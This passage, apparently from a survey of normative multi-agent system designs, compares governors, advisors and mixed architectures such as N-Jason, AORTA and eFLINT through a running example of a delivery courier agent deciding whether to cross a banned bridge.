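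Suppression never involves this comparison. In the Jason governor, the reasoners' utilities would already have to reflect it. The advisor's notifications are correct and prompt, but the courier gets some of the information it needs too late. The advisor notifies it of the ban at minute 20 but of the compensation only at minute 60, 35 minutes after the courier had to choose.

It is debatable whether crossing the bridge would be the better outcome. The city presumably wants the bridge clear but set the fine too low. The case for crossing would be stronger if the parcel contained urgent medicine, but the agent would then need a numerical value for delivering it on time. Mohajeri Parizi notes that people's preferences are difficult to translate into such numbers, which is one reason his agents use preferences that rank options instead.

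He also doubts that agents can look far enough ahead. In earlier work, he let agents analyse their own plan libraries before choosing a plan, but he left this analysis out of his thesis, partly because it is not feasible in highly dynamic environments and becomes a computational burden. For example, the courier's estimate of 75 minutes could easily be wrong, since the closure would send other traffic onto the ring road. Shams and colleagues' architecture allows for such changes by replanning from the point where the old plan was interrupted. Their implementation does not yet replan, so it could not respond to a closure at minute 20.

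### Mixed designs

Many of these disadvantages come from keeping both the norms and the decision about compliance on one side, either inside or outside the agent. Some designs keep the norms outside but let the agent decide whether to comply. In the clearest example, *N-Jason*, Lee, Padget and colleagues argue that agents governed by an external normative system must still be able to reason about compliance themselves. If an N-Jason courier dropped its duty to compensate the customer, the institution that issued the duty would still have a record of it.

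Yan and colleagues describe AORTA as a normative module that lets agents reason about norms. A programmer can thus keep normative reasoning separate from the rest of the agent without moving it to another agent.

A designer can also do the slow reasoning outside the agent and give it a short result to check quickly. Van Binsbergen and colleagues report an experiment with medical data in which eFLINT combined parts of the GDPR with a consortium's agreement and generated access-control policies from them. The courier's advisor does something similar when it sends `forbidden(cross(bridge))`. The courier stores this as a belief, so it needs no message at the junction, but the belief will be out of date if the city reopens the bridge and the advisor has no plan for reporting it.

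The courier might also solve the problem of the late notice by using a second advisor at minute 20, as the book buyer could, to test what would follow if the deadline passed before delivery. The test would show a duty to pay 10. The courier could then compare the two routes with a scoring rule like ν-BDI's, using its own estimates of the driving times. This would combine the advisor's information about the norms with the courier's information about its plans, but it would take extra computing time, and the courier would have to know which question to ask.

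Finally, a governor could sit between this courier and its motors to enforce a few absolute bans, such as one on driving into pedestrians. The advisor would still keep track of debts and deadlines, which a veto cannot enforce. The designer would have to decide whether to put the bridge ban in the governor or the advisor. If it were in the governor, the courier could no longer choose to cross, even when carrying urgent medicine.
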